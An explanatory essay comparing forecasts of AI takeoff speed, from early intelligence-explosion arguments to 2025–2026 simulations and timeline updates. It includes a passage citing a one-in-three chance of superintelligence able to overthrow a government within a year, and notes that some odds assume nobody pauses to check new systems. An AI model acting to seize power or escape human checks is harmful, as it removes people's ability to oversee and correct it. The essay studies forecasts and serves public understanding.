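If progress sped up, the cause would still need explaining, because a company that spends faster should progress faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how their research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how quickly each is growing. They found no public data on spending on these AI systems. The full breakdown would let economists estimate how much of an acceleration came from extra inputs and how much from better AI.

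A randomised trial would measure the gain from extra capability most directly. A laboratory could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same budget for experiments. At the threshold, a one-point difference between the models would change research output by about 15 per cent, which a small trial could easily miss, while a five-point difference should roughly double output. The trial would have to measure useful research results, since lines of code or hours saved could rise without any increase in those results. If repeated trials found that the gain per point was growing, a loop now below the threshold could cross it later.

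Comparing companies would help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If reasoning training caused both speed-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic should each stay on their new straight-line trends. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should speed up again as its agents take on more research.

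## Why do takeoff forecasts disagree?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Forecasts of its length range from days to decades, even though most forecasters now accept some version of the same feedback loop. They disagree about the returns to research, how far AI is from a ceiling, how short each round of the loop can get, and which bottlenecks remain once AI does the research.

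### Five early positions

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked each side to write down its curve of returns so that it could be tested against history. He expected high returns, based on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and he expected a takeoff to last "months or years, or days or seconds".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014). The speed at which a system improves is the skilled effort put into improving it (its "optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement. Once AI does the work, effort grows in proportion to capability, x. If resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance rises with the square root of x, the growth exponent is 0.5 and the loop stalls. If resistance falls as 1/x, the exponent is 2 and x becomes infinite in finite time. Bostrom didn't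 claim to know how resistance would change, but he thought a takeoff of days or weeks was plausible. According to AI Impacts, he called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes to days, "moderate" if it took months or years, and "slow" if it took decades or centuries.

In a debate that began in late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a single project's AI to improve itself, while the economist Robin Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms that trade with and copy one another. In Hanson's view, the loop would span the whole economy and no project would get far ahead. In a growth model he published in 2001, machine intelligence raises economic growth from 4.3 per cent a year to about 40 per cent, so output doubles every two years instead of every 16. Growth in the model is much faster but still exponential, so it isn't an explosion in Good's sense.

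François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems already exist and progress roughly linearly, because each gain runs into new bottlenecks. His main example was science, which has absorbed exponentially more people and money without speeding up. But the Jones model predicts the same steady progress from those growing inputs whatever r is, so the example doesn't show what would happen if AI supplied the research effort itself.

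Paul Christiano took a middle position in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), arguing that weaker AI will already have transformed the world before very powerful AI arrives. He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, works through a case where AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one to three times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which also doubles the total, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. AI would have added little to the total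 over the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

The test measures how quickly AI spreads through the economy while AI is still a small part of it. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using economic output this way. The objection is reasonable for a self-improvement loop inside one company, which could make a lot of progress before it showed up in economic statistics.

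### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden replaced these broad positions with numbers in the 2025 simulation published by Forethought. It starts when AI fully automates research at one company, replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's chips stay fixed. Each time software doubles, the next doubling takes

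2^(q(1/r − 1))

times as long, where q measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel. Each doubling also lowers r by the same amount, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

The first input is the immediate jump in the pace of software progress. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model gave estimates of 10 to 28 times the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

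Their median r of 1.2 is the result of several judgement calls. They began with 1.4 from computer vision and doubled it, because better training also makes models more capable. They then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. From there they cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen with time. Several of these adjustments are each large enough to determine whether r ends up above 1.

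By one estimate, a person learns over a lifetime with about a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to train the first fully automated AI researcher. Better data and learning methods might improve on human efficiency by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Allowing for uncertainty in the first figure, the ceiling would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of that first AI researcher, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

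Davidson and Houlden then ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. For the speed-up, r and q, every doubling within the range was equally likely. For the ceiling, every year was. The share of runs that reached a given result is its probability:

| Progress, at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
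| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These odds apply only if full automation happens and nobody pauses to check the new systems.

To show which input matters most, the next table gives the model's results for the first year after full automation. With every input at its median, that year contains about 4.4 years of progress. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their medians.

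| Input | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 to 32) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns, r (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.0 years | 11 years, the ceiling |
| Distance to the ceiling (6 to 16 years) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Gain from parallel work, q (0.15 to 0.6) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The returns (r) matter most, and the initial speed-up matters almost as much. The ceiling matters a lot only when r is high enough for software to reach it within the year.

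With the median values, progress also accelerates less than the word "explosion" implies. Most of the 4.4 years come from the eightfold jump, after which the pace rises by only about another third before r falls below 1 and progress starts to slow.

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In the simulation, the case with a six-year ceiling stops accelerating at about that point, but it still produces 3.4 years of progress in one year. A sceptic who predicts a slow takeoff therefore also has to argue that the initial jump would be small, for instance because the need to run experiments limits research.

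### AI 2027

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. They estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, with no growth in the computing power used for training, and then how much AI would speed up the work. The last column below combines their medians, assuming that the speed-up rises by a constant percentage for each unit of work done.

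| Stage | Time with people alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4.8 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 3.6 months |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 1.9 months |

The three stages take about ten months in total, close to the forecasters' own median of about a year. Each stage needs roughly five times as much work as the last, but the speed-up grows at least as fast, so the stages get shorter. If the speed-up stopped growing at 25 times, they would take about five years.

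The uncertainty around the medians is enormous. For the last stage, the 80 per cent interval for people working without AI runs from 2.4 to a million years. At the upper end, the work would still take about 1,700 years with AI at the speeds in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and their interval for the arrival of superintelligence extended beyond 2100.

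### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Once AI has automated coding, experiments become the bottleneck, and better taste produces more progress per experiment. Better taste alone can accelerate takeoff if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

In the newer forecast's median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last, whereas in AI 2027 each took about 30 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes two months, six doublings take about 20 months in the newer forecast and about 6 in AI 2027. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, based on how quickly AI has gone from the bottom to the top of the human range in other skills. Improvements in taste alone still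 made each doubling faster than the last in 38 per cent of the newer forecast's simulations.

The new model also lets the supply of chips grow, so takeoff can continue where the software loop alone would stall. Eli Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 60 per cent within three years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the role of chips clearer. It uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't assume full automation of coding or superhuman taste, but research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations.

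Forecasts of when takeoff starts have moved much more than forecasts of its shape. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they shortened their forecasts slightly and began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to full automation.

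METR then found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4 per cent. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work.

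One of Lifland and colleagues' methods kept only the small fraction of simulations that had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. They couldn't establish why the other runs were wrong. If the cause is something the model leaves out, the remaining runs may match the speed-up for the wrong reason. Their simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, and they give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

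### Erdil, Kokotajlo and Patel

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by the podcaster Patel (2026), Kokotajlo discussed the new forecasts with Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil meant a loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on fixed chips and roughly fixed real-world data, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

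Erdil's estimate is less of an outlier than it sounds. Davidson and Houlden put the odds of ten years of progress in four months at 10 per cent, and in a year at 20 per cent, so their odds for six months must lie in between. But their odds assume that AI research is already fully automated, while Erdil's also cover the chance that automation doesn't come in time. Unless he thinks automation is certain within three years, his odds of an explosion after automation must be higher than 10 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo is the one who disagrees with the simulation, both on how soon automation will come and on what follows.

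Patel changed his mind within a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he doubted that AI was close to learning as people do, since laboratories were still training models on one skill after another (Patel, 2025). Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026).

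He still thought the missing abilities mattered, but he now argued that AI research can do without them. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without showing much ability to ask deep questions or start new fields. Mathematicians value those abilities more than a long list of settled conjectures, but an AI laboratory mostly wants methods that work, and persistent search through known ideas can find many of those.

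The comparison is good evidence that AI can produce and combine ideas, but weaker evidence that it can test them, because testing a new training method may require a large experiment. Patel's forecast therefore depends, as the simulations do, on how much the need for experiments slows progress.

### Few of the disagreements are mathematical

The table sets out the main assumptions side by side.

| Forecast | Returns | Ceiling | Rounds and bottlenecks | Growth that follows |
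|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | high | far above people | rounds may become very short | explosive |
| Bostrom | depend on resistance | far above people | days or weeks possible | exponential or faster |
| Hanson | shared across the economy | not the main limit | the pace of the whole economy | a steeper exponential |
| Chollet | cancelled by friction | set by the surroundings | new bottlenecks after each gain | linear or S-shaped |
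| Christiano | rise gradually | not the main limit | years, as AI spreads | continuous acceleration |
| Forethought | r about 1.2 at first | 6–16 years of progress away | fixed chips for experiments | a jump, slight acceleration, then an S-curve |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | each doubling 30% shorter | beyond superintelligence | stages of a few months | acceleration for about a year |
| *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* | each doubling 20% longer from taste alone | rarely matters before superintelligence | experiments, eased by new chips | a stall unless chips keep growing |
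| Erdil | probably too weak for a long software loop | may come early | chips and real-world data | full automation around 2040 |
| Patel | high for persistent search | beyond the best experts | few in AI research | superintelligence by 2030 |

These forecasters would get the same results from the same equation and inputs. The AI 2027 timelines model did contain a mathematical mistake, but it could be settled. Its creators had assumed, without noticing, that doubling research productivity would always double the growth rate of software, as if ideas never got harder to find. Correcting this and lowering their estimates of how much early AI systems would help moved their median date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

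Some disputes are only about definitions. A two-year takeoff is "moderate" on Bostrom's scale but could be slow or fast by Christiano's test, depending on how quickly the economy grew beforehand.

The choice of equation is harder to classify because a mathematical assumption can also be a testable claim about laboratories. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between researchers and experiments, so a shortage of experiments never caps research output. An experiment could test that assumption, as well as the size of the initial jump, r, and the rate at which research taste improves, but nobody can measure the ceiling from far below it.

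Better measurements of AI research can't resolve all of the disagreement. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied progress towards automating AI research, whereas many people with longer forecasts doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step may require data from outside AI research that takes time to collect, so evidence of a strong self-improvement loop inside a laboratory shouldn't persuade these forecasters. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

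### How the forecasts have held up

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it, while heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

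The AI 2027 scenario has a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 per cent. By November, though, Lifland and colleagues judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true because the first combines many measures and the second covers only AI's effect on research. The scenario's takeoff forecast remains untested, since its superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027.

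METR's result also cast doubt on more cautious views. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Erdil's forecast has also changed since an earlier interview with Patel, in which he and Tamay Besiroglu put artificial general intelligence three decades away. Chollet's expectation of linear progress fits badly with a capability index that began rising almost twice as fast, although one increase in the rate doesn't show that it will keep increasing.

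The idea most in doubt is that the economy would give several years' warning. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If that happened, there would be no time for the four-year doubling of world output that his 2018 test requires, since output growing at about 3 per cent a year takes more than 23 years to double. In the comment that appears to be his, the chance of a fast takeoff had already risen from 30 per cent to 40 or 50.

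None of this confirms a fast takeoff. METR's result mainly supports earlier dates for automation, since a weak loop can also double the pace of research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Davidson and Houlden's odds apply only after full automation, which no company has reached.
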